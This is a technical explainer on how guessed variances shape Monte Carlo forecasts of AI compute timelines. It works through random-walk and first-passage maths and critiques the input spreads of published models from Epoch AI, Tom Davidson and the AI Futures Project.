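# How sensitive long-range AI compute forecasts are to guessed variances

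## What a simulated compute forecast reports

Compute forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as being able to replace a company's programmers. The forecaster projects how much computing power developers will have for training AI systems and how efficiently they will use it, picks an amount of computation that should be enough for that ability, and works out when the projection reaches that amount.

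Nobody knows the growth rates well, so many forecasters give more than a single date. They simulate the future thousands of times, with somewhat different growth each time, and report the percentage of simulations in which an event happens by a given year, such as 10% by 2030. They have to decide how widely growth can vary between simulations. Sometimes they have data to settle this, but often they guess, and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone.

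### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

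Developers also get more out of each operation as they find better training methods and better data. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If it runs at tenfold a year, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 a year from now. The actual rate is hard to pin down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a range of roughly two to six times a year. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. Ho adds that his answer might change from day to day.

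Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. In a simple example from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.

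The two factors are less independent than multiplying them implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from larger training runs. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the paper's results at 10^23 depend on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

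### How compute became the yardstick

The idea is older than modern AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the operations per second in a human brain. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, he predicted in 1988 that machines would match people in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made the same kind of comparison around 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s.

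In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", rather than to run a brain-like system. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The medians of her main estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Most of that range came from uncertainty about how long a stretch of experience a model needs before it can tell whether it did well. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of around 2050.

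Compute appeals to forecasters partly because they can count it, and partly because simple functions of it predict a model's performance remarkably well, as research on scaling laws showed in 2020 and 2022. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model from Epoch AI, argues that few other factors have as much predictive power, once one adjusts for better software. It also acknowledges that the approach leaves out the supply of data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number.

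Cotra's dates have held up less well than her method. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra said she had spent the least time on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that, by early 2026, the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s.

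### Logarithms and 80% intervals

Compute that grows fivefold a year grows 3,125-fold in five years, which is how the *International AI Safety Report* gets its figure of roughly 3,000 times more training compute by 2030. Such numbers quickly become unwieldy, so modellers use base-ten logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Fivefold annual growth is about 0.7 OOM a year, or about 3.5 OOM over five years.

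On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is also a sum. If training compute adds 0.7 OOM a year and algorithmic progress adds 1.0, Ho's best guess, the total is 1.7 OOM a year, or about fiftyfold. The drift is the average yearly growth of the logarithm of effective compute. The threshold is the level of effective compute at which the modeller assumes the event will happen. At a steady 1.7 OOM a year, effective compute would reach a threshold 6 OOM away in about three and a half years.

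Modellers usually describe uncertainty about a growth rate with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean for its centre and a standard deviation for its width. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side, and for a normal distribution it extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one. Lognormal distributions suit growth multiples, which can't fall below zero and which people tend to get wrong by a factor ("it could be five times higher") more than by a fixed amount.

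Ho's interval for algorithmic progress, twofold to fiftyfold a year around a best guess of tenfold, is symmetric in logarithms. It runs from 0.3 to 1.7 OOM a year, or 0.7 either side of 1.0. If one reads the interval as lognormal, dividing 0.7 by 1.28 gives a standard deviation of about 0.55 OOM a year. The same calculation recovers the spread behind most published intervals. The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median. Here the median is tenfold a year and the mean is about 22-fold, so it matters which one a forecaster means by "average growth".

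With a spread of 0.55 OOM, if the rate stays fixed for five years, efficiency improves 32-fold at the low end of the interval and more than 300-million-fold at the high end.

### From random draws to a percentage

Monte Carlo simulation, which takes its name from the casino, replaces a hard calculation with a large number of random draws. For a compute forecast it goes like this:

1. Draw the inputs. The computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from the distribution that the modeller has specified. Say it draws 0.6 OOM a year for training compute and 0.9 for algorithmic progress.
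2. Project each year. Effective compute grows by 1.5 OOM a year, plus or minus a random shock for the year if the model includes shocks.
3. Compare with the threshold. If that lies 6 OOM above the starting level, and there are no shocks, effective compute reaches it after four years.
4. Repeat with fresh draws. The next simulated future might get 0.5 and 0.3, grow by 0.8 OOM a year, and need seven and a half years.
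5. Count the futures in which the event happens by the year of interest.

Each simulated future is called a run. If the question is whether the event happens within five years, only the first of these two runs counts. If 1,000 out of 10,000 runs cross the threshold within five years, the outcome share is 10%. Published models have more parts, and many draw the threshold at random too, but the counting is the same. For example, in a 2023 forecast that estimates its threshold by a method called the Direct Approach, Epoch AI defines the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the percentage of its "rollouts" in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

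### Four sources of doubt

The limited number of runs is the only source of uncertainty that a faster computer can reduce. Each run gives a yes or a no, like a respondent in an opinion poll, so the standard error is calculated the same way. If an infinite number of runs would give a share p, the result of a single run has variance p(1 − p), and the share from N independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a share of 10% and 10,000 runs, this is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The standard error would be 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.03 with a million.

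That formula depends only on p and N, so invented inputs could give the same 0.3 points as inputs based on years of work with the data. Choosing a different variance can also change the share a great deal while the standard error stays small. For example, if effective compute in the target year has a lognormal distribution and 10% of runs clear the threshold, doubling the standard deviation of its logarithm while keeping the median fixed raises the share to about 26%, with a standard error of 0.4 points.

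Volatility is the standard deviation of the new random shocks to growth each year. A chip shortage or a rush of investment might cause such a shock. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over a long forecast, good and bad years partly cancel out. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of the shocks' effect, but it doesn't make future growth less variable.

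An error in the long-run growth rate doesn't cancel out over the years. Rate uncertainty is the standard deviation of a growth rate that the computer draws once and holds for the whole run. The miss that Astral Codex Ten describes is of this kind. The gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth is less than half an OOM in any one year, but it compounds to more than a factor of 200 after five years. Better data can narrow rate uncertainty, but a short record often can't separate it from volatility. For example, the sixfold growth in 2023 could be a one-off or the end of a period of faster growth.

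The model also rests on structural assumptions, which are choices about how its parts fit together rather than what values go into them. A simulation that draws compute growth and algorithmic progress independently assumes that either could stall without slowing the other. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right about scale, a slump in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and the simulation would have too few runs in which both are slow.

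The shape of a curve can matter even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, long set the threshold in its model by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that a huge weakness of this method is that people disagree strongly about whether task length grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. Kokotajlo had tried both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Switching to a plain exponential, with every other setting unchanged, delayed the predicted date for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. More runs of either version would not have revealed this effect, because every run of a version assumes the same type of growth.

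### A probability inside a model

So an outcome share is the probability of the event if the model has the right form and the inputs vary as the modeller specified. Forecasters mostly know this, and many publish a separate overall judgement. Epoch AI warned that the outputs of its 2023 model were not its authors' "all-things-considered views". In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that the model leaves out. The 90th percentile moved much further, from 2062 to 2085. That seems sensible, since undiscovered mistakes are a reason to widen a forecast as well as to shift it.

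The two kinds of number can differ even when they come from the same people. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute fed predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. The model produced earlier dates than the forecasters gave when asked directly. The forecasters may have distrusted the model, or they may never have worked out what their inputs implied.

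A more recent case shows how much can depend on the condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its model, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Three months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from a report by the evaluator METR that the speed-up had reached 1.7. The group looked for what was wrong with the model, although an event with a 4% chance can happen even if the model is right.

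## Build a small simulation and vary its spread

A model small enough to check by hand shows most of the ways a guessed variance can affect a forecast. Suppose effective compute has to grow by 10 OOM to reach the threshold, and its drift is 0.5 OOM a year, with 0.3 from training compute and 0.2 from algorithmic progress. Without randomness, effective compute reaches the threshold in year 20. Below, the gap and the drift stay fixed, and only the spread changes.

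These are round numbers, and the growth rate is slow by current standards. The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* multiply to between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, or 1.0 to 1.5 OOM, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative 1 OOM. Converting the results below to a drift of 1 OOM a year with the same gap means halving all the dates, multiplying each volatility by 1.4 and doubling each rate uncertainty.

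### A random walk with drift

Each year the logarithm of effective compute rises by the drift, plus or minus a random shock:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + 0.5 + σZ(t), starting from X(0) = 0

Here X is the number of OOM gained since the start, σ is the volatility, and Z(t) is a new draw each year from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). X follows a random walk with drift. As the time step shrinks from a year toward zero, X approaches Brownian motion with drift, and effective compute approaches geometric Brownian motion, the textbook model of a stock price.

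The shocks in a random walk are permanent. If effective compute gets an extra 0.5 OOM in year 3, it is still 0.5 OOM higher in year 15 than it would otherwise have been. The alternative is a fixed trend line with temporary deviations, where a good year doesn't raise the next one. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared the two models using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons, although most of the cost records were too short to test formally whether shocks last. For AI compute, permanent shocks seem a reasonable first guess, since data centres built in a boom and better training methods remain available afterwards. A chip shortage might have only a temporary effect if developers catch up on their orders later.

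The choice between a random walk and temporary deviations matters a lot. At a volatility of 0.5, about 10% of random walks are above the threshold in year 15, compared with about 3 in 10 million runs with temporary deviations of the same size.

In pseudocode, the simulation is:

```
gap = 10           # OOM from start to threshold
drift = 0.5        # OOM per year
volatility = 0.5   # sd of each year's shock
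rate_sd = 0        # rate uncertainty, off for now
runs = 100000
above = 0
crossed = 0

repeat runs times:
    rate = normal(drift, rate_sd)      # once per run
    x = 0
    hit = false
    for year = 1 to 15:
        shock = normal(0, volatility)  # afresh each year
        x = x + rate + shock
        if x >= gap: hit = true
    if x >= gap: above = above + 1
    if hit: crossed = crossed + 1

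print above / runs, crossed / runs
```

There is only one shock a year in this code, although two things are growing. That's enough as long as the shocks to compute and to algorithms are independent, because the variances of independent quantities add. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM for compute and 0.3 for algorithms, their sum has a variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. (Shocks that tend to strike both at once would give a larger total.)

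### The share above the threshold

This version of the model doesn't really need a simulation. After T years, X is 0.5T plus the sum of T independent shocks. Each shock has variance σ², so the sum has variance σ²T and standard deviation σ√T. The sum of normal draws is also normal. The share of runs above the threshold in year T is therefore the chance that a normal quantity with mean 0.5T and standard deviation σ√T exceeds 10:

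share above = Φ((0.5T − 10)/(σ√T))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The fraction inside the brackets is the distance between the median run and the threshold, measured in standard deviations. For example, in year 15 the median run has gained 7.5 OOM and is 2.5 short. With a volatility of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √15 = 1.94 OOM, so the threshold is 1.29 standard deviations away, and Φ(−1.29) is 9.8%.

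| Volatility (OOM) | Above in year 15 | Above in year 20 | Above in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 26% | 50% | 69% |

Guessing a volatility of 1.0 instead of 0.2 multiplies the share in year 15 by more than 400, even when the gap, drift and central date stay the same. A reader who looked only at the year-20 column would not see this sensitivity.

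The columns move in opposite directions because the median run passes the threshold in year 20. Before then, a run is above the threshold only if it has had good luck, and larger shocks mean more runs have had enough. After year 20, larger shocks likewise leave more runs below the threshold through bad luck. In both cases, extra variance pulls the share of runs above the threshold towards 50%. With a large enough volatility, the model would give nearly 50% for every year, including the first.

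Someone who doesn't know the volatility and enters a large value to be safe is therefore also claiming that early arrival is fairly likely, so a wide input isn't automatically cautious. The large value gives the more alarming answer if the question is whether society has 15 years to prepare, and the small value looks optimistic if an investor needs the technology to exist by year 25.

Simulation is imprecise for probabilities as small as this 0.06%. In 10,000 runs, about six would be above the threshold, with a standard error of 2.5. A formula, when one exists, is worth using for outcomes this rare, and it is also a good test of the code.

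### A growth rate held for the whole run

So far, every run has had the same long-run growth rate, and only the yearly shocks have differed. The next simulation has no shocks (`volatility = 0`) and draws a separate growth rate for each run, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (`rate_sd = 0.2`).

The share above the threshold in year 15 is now about 20%. A volatility of 0.2 gave 0.06%.

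To gain 10 OOM in 15 years, a run has to average 0.67 OOM a year, which is 0.17 more than the drift. If the simulation draws one growth rate per run and keeps it for all 15 years, that rate has to be at least 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, which happens in about one run in five. If it draws a new rate each year, the average of the 15 draws has to reach 0.67. Good and bad years mostly cancel, so this average has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√15 = 0.05, which puts 0.67 about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

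A run with a rate of 0.7 adds an extra 0.2 OOM to X every year, which comes to 3 OOM by year 15. Rate uncertainty s produces a standard deviation of sT after T years, while volatility σ produces σ√T. When s and σ are both 0.2, the two standard deviations are equal in year 1, but they grow to 3.0 and 0.77 OOM by year 15 and to 5.0 and 1.0 OOM by year 25. That is why the share of runs above the threshold in year 25 is 69% with rate uncertainty and 99.4% with volatility.

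A modeller can turn rate uncertainty into volatility without noticing, by moving one line of the pseudocode, the draw of `rate`, inside the yearly loop. The result then falls from 20% to 0.06%, but the input file and a description such as "we assume growth of 0.5 ± 0.2 OOM a year" stay the same. Anyone judging a forecast should check whether the code draws the rate once per run or once per year before deciding whether 0.2 is too wide.

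Epoch AI's 2023 model draws one growth rate for spending and another for algorithmic progress at the start of each rollout, and adds no new shocks to either in the yearly updates. It also cuts off the distribution for spending growth below −1% a year. Without such a cut-off, a normal distribution always includes some negative rates. In the example, 0.6% of runs draw a negative rate and never reach the threshold, so the share that has reached it approaches 99.4% over time rather than 100%.

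Most real forecasts should have both kinds of spread. If the rate and the shocks are independent, their variances add:

variance of X in year T = σ²T + s²T²

and the share above the threshold is Φ((0.5T − 10)/√(σ²T + s²T²)). With a volatility of 0.5 and a rate uncertainty of 0.2, the variance in year 15 is 3.75 + 9 = 12.75. The standard deviation is 3.57 OOM, not much more than the 3.0 that comes from the rate alone, and the share is 24%. In year 25 it is 67%. Getting the volatility exactly right would hardly change either figure.

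The two terms are equal when T = σ²/s², which here is a little over six years. Up to that point the shocks contribute more to the spread, and beyond it the rate does. Farmer and Lafond split the error of a forecast in the same way, but they derive the rate uncertainty from the data. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of growth with volatility σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√m. Putting that in place of s turns the variance into σ²(T + T²/m). (Their full formula also has a correction for not knowing σ, which matters when m is small.)

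On that reading, about six years of data with a volatility of 0.5 would give a rate uncertainty of 0.2. Uncertainty about the rate adds more to the forecast's spread than volatility does once the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, as AI forecasts often do. The formula σ/√m also assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes. Allowing for the possibility that the next 15 years differ from the last six would increase s.

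### Above the threshold, or past it

The formulas so far count the runs that are above the threshold in year T. But forecasts are usually about whether the threshold is crossed by year T, and a run can cross in year 12 and be back below in year 15. If the event is the training of a model that can do some job, it has still happened even if effective compute later falls, so the share should include every run that has crossed by year T.

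For a random walk in continuous time there is an exact formula for this, the first-passage probability. With a gap a and drift μ, it is:

share crossed by T = Φ((μT − a)/(σ√T)) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ((−a − μT)/(σ√T))

The first term is the share of runs above the threshold, as before. The second adds the runs that have crossed it and fallen back below. At a volatility of 0.5, these make up 1.9% of all runs in year 15 and raise the total from 9.8% to 11.7%, so about a sixth of the runs that have crossed by then have fallen back.

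The second term is easiest to understand without drift. A run that has just touched the threshold is then equally likely to go up or down, so for every run that ends above the threshold, another has touched it and ended below. The share that has crossed the threshold is therefore exactly double the share that ends above it. Upward drift makes it harder to fall back, and the exponential factor accounts for this. Molini, Talkner and colleagues (2010), in *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion*, derive the result with a method they credit to Lord Kelvin. They place an imaginary mirror-image starting point on the far side of the threshold and choose its weight so that the two sources cancel at the threshold. Their equation is for a quantity that falls to zero, and it gives the probability of *not* having arrived. The crossing probability here is 1 minus the equation's result for a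 starting value of 10 and a drift of −0.5.

The formula is hard to compute directly because it multiplies a huge number by a tiny one. At a volatility of 0.5, these are e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷, and Φ(−9.04), about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Below a volatility of roughly 0.12, the exponential is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Giner and Smyth (2016) avoid this problem in the R package *statmod* by working with logarithms until the last step. Their function `pinvgauss`, given a time of 15, a mean of 20 and a dispersion of 1/400, returns the 11.7%.

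Those arguments come from the distribution of the crossing time, which is inverse Gaussian. Its mean is the gap divided by the drift, which is 20 years here whatever the volatility. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), which treats particles drifting towards a receiver, gives the same formula for the mean and a shape parameter of a²/σ², where a is the gap and σ is the volatility. For a volatility of 0.5, the shape is 100/0.25 = 400, and the dispersion is its reciprocal, 0.0025.

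| Volatility (OOM) | Crossed by year 15 | Crossed by year 20 | Crossed by year 25 | Median crossing (years) | Mean crossing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 52% | 99.5% | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 54% | 87% | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 33% | 59% | 77% | 18.2 | 20 |

The probability at year 20 is no longer 50%. Larger shocks now bring the median date forward, by almost two years at a volatility of 1.0, while a long tail of late runs keeps the mean at 20. Reporting only the mean date would therefore hide the effect of volatility. When the rate is uncertain, the mean date doesn't exist, because rates close to zero produce crossing times without limit.

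The `crossed` counter in the pseudocode won't reproduce this table. At a volatility of 0.5 it gives about 10.1% in year 15, because the code checks each run only once a year and misses any that cross the threshold in March and fall back below it by December. *A matched asymptotic expansions approach to continuity corrections for discretely sampled options* (Howison and Steinberg, 2005) describes the same bias in finance, where some contracts pay out only if a price touches a set level. Smaller time steps reduce the error slowly. According to *Discrete Barrier Approximations* (2023), it shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps.

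There is a better fix. If a run is below the threshold at the start and at the end of a year, the chance that it crossed in between is

exp(−2 × (shortfall at start) × (shortfall at end)/σ²)

A run that is 0.3 OOM short one December and 0.2 short the next, with a volatility of 0.5, has a 62% chance of having crossed during the year. If the code calculates this probability for each year and counts a crossing with that probability, the yearly simulation gives 11.7%, up to sampling error. *Discrete Barrier Approximations* also describes a quicker correction, which lowers the threshold by 0.58 times the standard deviation of one step. This correction is accurate when steps are short, but with yearly steps in this example it gives about 13%, which is too high, because the drift in one step is as large as the shock.

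Whether the continuous figure is better depends on what X stands for. If developers train a frontier model once or twice a year, a crossing that lasts three weeks might never lead to a model, and 10.1% could be closer to the truth than 11.7%. A more basic problem is that X falls in 16% of years at a volatility of 0.5, and in 31% at 1.0. These falls make sense if X measures what developers can currently afford to train, but not if it measures the largest model trained to date, because a record can't go down. If X is a record, the modeller should use each simulated run's highest level so far, which makes being above the threshold the same as having crossed it.

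The probability of being above the requirement in year t and the probability of having reached it by year t are also the same in a model with rate uncertainty and no shocks. A run with a positive rate stays above the requirement once it gets there, and a run with a negative rate never reaches it. That is why Epoch AI could count the runs above the requirement in year t and report the result as a probability "by year t". If someone added yearly shocks to the model and counted the same way, the reported probabilities would be too low, because the count would miss runs that had reached the requirement and then fallen back below it.

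### Mean and median

Increasing the variance raises the mean level of effective compute but leaves the median unchanged. The normal distribution is symmetric in X, but X is the logarithm of effective compute, which has no upper limit and cannot fall below zero. High runs therefore raise the mean more than low runs reduce it. If one run is 1 OOM above the median and another is 1 OOM below it, the first has ten times the median effective compute and the second has a tenth, so their average is about five times the median. If they are 2 OOMs above and below instead, their average is about 50 times the median.

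For the random walk, the logarithm of the mean is

log₁₀(mean) = 0.5T + 1.15σ²T

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. In year 15 the median run has 10^7.5 times the effective compute it began with, for any volatility. The mean is 10^8.2 times the starting level at a volatility of 0.2, 10^11.8 at 0.5 and 10^24.8 at 1.0. In the middle case "expected effective compute" is well past the threshold of 10^10, although 90% of runs are below it. The mean reaches the threshold before year 13, when only 2% of runs are above it.

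A simulation won't estimate this mean reliably. At a volatility of 0.5, half of the mean comes from runs more than 4.5 standard deviations above the median, which occur about four times in a million. Most batches of 10,000 runs contain none, so their average is far too low. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because it doesn't depend on the variance, so they can calculate it without estimating one. When the growth rate is uncertain, the gap between the mean and the median grows with T². A rate uncertainty of 0.2 alone puts the mean more than 10 OOM above the median by year 15.

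This can also go wrong in the code. Textbooks and software libraries usually specify geometric Brownian motion by the growth rate of the mean, in natural logarithms. The logarithm grows more slowly than that rate, by half the variance. Suppose a modeller converts a drift of 0.5 OOM and a volatility of 0.5 OOM to natural logarithms, which gives 1.15 for each, and passes them to such a function. The median run then grows by 1.15 − 1.15²/2 = 0.49 a year in natural logarithms, or 0.21 OOM, and reaches the threshold in year 47 instead of year 20. Raising the volatility slows the median run, so a sensitivity test meant to change only the spread also moves the central date.

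## How published AI forecasts set their spreads

The small simulation had one threshold and one average growth rate, so its author had to guess only a couple of widths. Published models have many more uncertain inputs, and someone has to choose a distribution for each. The five models discussed here, which date from 2023 to 2026, draw these inputs once per run and then follow fixed equations. Their documentation doesn't describe random yearly shocks. Their spread comes from rate uncertainty and from uncertainty about thresholds, ceilings and other constants, with volatility set to zero.

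### The Direct Approach, input by input

The 2023 model from Epoch AI is the easiest to take apart, because an appendix lists its equations. It is now mostly of historical interest, since its 10th-percentile date for transformative AI was 2025. For each year of each run, the model checks whether

A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

where I is the money a developer can spend on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms since 2022. Their product is effective compute, T is the threshold, and the outcome share is the percentage of runs that pass.

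Spending starts at about $60 million and grows at a rate drawn for the run. It can't outgrow the world economy, so each run also draws a ceiling, expressed as a share of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year). The 80% interval for the ceiling is 0.0137% to 1.46% of GWP, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. Spending bends towards the ceiling along a curve:

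κ(v, l) = l(1 − exp(−v/l))

Here v is what spending would be without a ceiling and l is the ceiling. When v is much smaller than l, actual spending is almost equal to v. When v reaches l, actual spending is 63% of the ceiling.

Algorithmic progress has a ceiling of the same form. The model calculates the yearly rate of progress by multiplying two random draws, the rate of progress in computer vision and a "domain transfer multiplier" for how much faster or slower progress will be in potentially transformative AI. For hardware, Epoch took an existing projection of the speed of top graphics chips and added gains from tailoring chips to AI workloads. These gains grow at a randomly drawn rate up to a limit of 250-fold. To convert speed into FLOP per dollar, the model assumes that a chip costs $5,000 and lasts longer when hardware improves more slowly: three years if speeds rise by 30% a year,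 twelve if they don't rise at all.

The model is named after how it sets T. Epoch reasoned that AI would be transformative once it could write scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from human ones. The key input is how many tokens (word fragments) of an AI's output a human judge must read to reliably tell it from human writing. A second input, the slowdown factor, is how many more tokens a human needs than an ideal statistical judge would. A scaling law then converts these two numbers into training compute.

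| Input | 80% interval | Where the width came from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 34% to 91% a year, later revised | Past training costs |
| Ceiling on spending | 0.0137% to 1.46% of GWP | Tentative judgement |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.24 to 0.78 OOM a year | A 2022 study |
| Domain transfer multiplier | 0.36 to 1.24 | Internal poll |
| Ceiling on algorithmic progress | 2.2 to 12 OOM | Internal poll |
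| Gains from specialised chips | 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year | Internal poll |
| Tokens a judge needs | 2,000 to 222,000 | Internal poll |
| Slowdown factor | 6.5 to 430 | Internal poll |

Five of these eight widths, including the most important ones, come from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The appendix's figures give the rate of algorithmic progress a standard deviation of about 0.25 OOM a year. Fixing the transfer multiplier at its mean would reduce this to 0.12, so the multiplier's polled spread roughly doubles the uncertainty in the rate.

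The polls have an even larger effect on the threshold. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that further training could remove. With Epoch's central values for the scaling law, cutting excess loss tenfold takes about 6.5 OOM more compute. The polled interval of 2 OOM for the judge's tokens therefore becomes an interval of about 13 OOM for training compute, before counting the slowdown factor. Epoch then moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on the logarithmic scale, because the method gives something closer to an upper bound than a best guess. The interval is still more than 9 OOM wide after this change. A further adjustment lowered the weight on requirements that existing training runs had already met. The interval for spending growth in the table changes compute by only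 about 1.1 OOM over seven years.

The share of runs that reach the threshold is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median date is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The share rises by only six points between 2050 and 2100, probably because spending and algorithms are close to their ceilings in most of the remaining runs. Until January 2024, Epoch left out runs that did not reach the threshold before 2100. Leaving them out of the current figures would raise the 2030 share from 57% to 63% and the 2050 share from 85% to 93%, so it is worth checking whether a published share covers all runs.

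The inputs are less clear than the shares. In October 2023 Epoch raised its estimate of spending growth, which had been 34% to 91% a year. The main text now gives 146% to 246%, but the appendix still lists N(62.7, 22.3), a normal distribution whose 80% interval is the old range. The new figures may be ratios to the previous year's spending, which would mean growth of 46% to 146%, closer to the historical range of 26% to 151% that Epoch cites. At the middle of each interval, and without a ceiling, spending would grow over seven years about 30-fold with the old figures, 110-fold if the new ones are ratios, and 2,000-fold if they are growth rates.

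The appendix contains other mismatches. Its distribution for algorithmic progress, N(0.550, 0.156), matches an earlier staff poll rather than the computer vision study that replaced it. The formula for the 250-fold limit on chip specialisation uses "max" instead of "min", so anyone who copied it would give every run at least a 250-fold gain from the first year. The formula for a chip's lifetime uses the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's, while the text uses the growth rate, and this turns the three-year lifetime in Epoch's example into ten months. The 57% presumably comes from the revised inputs, but a reader can't reproduce it from the appendix and would do better to start with Epoch's published code.

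### Four models with feedback

Epoch warned that a model which only extends past trends can overstate the chance of very late dates. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the basis of his 2023 report, also simulates some of the economic forces behind the trends. As AI automates more tasks, it raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which makes more AI affordable. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains how each time step's output determines the capital, computing power and automation available in the next. The model takes the paths of the workforce and general productivity as inputs.

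Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis that used 10,000 samples of the model's inputs, drawn from distributions that represent Davidson's own beliefs. The median date for AGI, defined here as AI that could do all cognitive work, is 2043 (the description gives 2045, presumably from another version). The 10th percentile is 2029 and the 90th is beyond 2100. This lopsidedness is normal when a model divides a distance by an uncertain growth rate, since halving the rate adds twice as many years as doubling it removes.

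The amount of compute required for AGI is also uncertain. The median estimate is about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and Epoch published an "aggressive" version of the analysis that changes only the distribution of this requirement.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their simulation at a later point, when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. They hold computing hardware constant and simulate how fast AI then improves its own software. The model draws only four numbers:

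- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32 times
- the returns to research, r, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates
- the benefit of adding researchers in parallel, p, from 0.15 to 0.6

The rest of the calculation is deterministic. By the authors' estimate, software had recently doubled about every three months, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.3, doublings get 3% shorter each time if r is 1.2, 14% shorter if r is 3.6, and 37% longer if r is 0.4. The model also lowers r a little with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

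The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers the periods before and after AI takes over the work of AI researchers. Its inputs include how quickly AI gets better at coding and at research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising experiments. Each run draws most inputs at random, and a set of differential equations then determines the rest of the run. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo wonders whether to give new paradigms some chance each year of changing the slope of progress. The published model doesn't include these rare random events.

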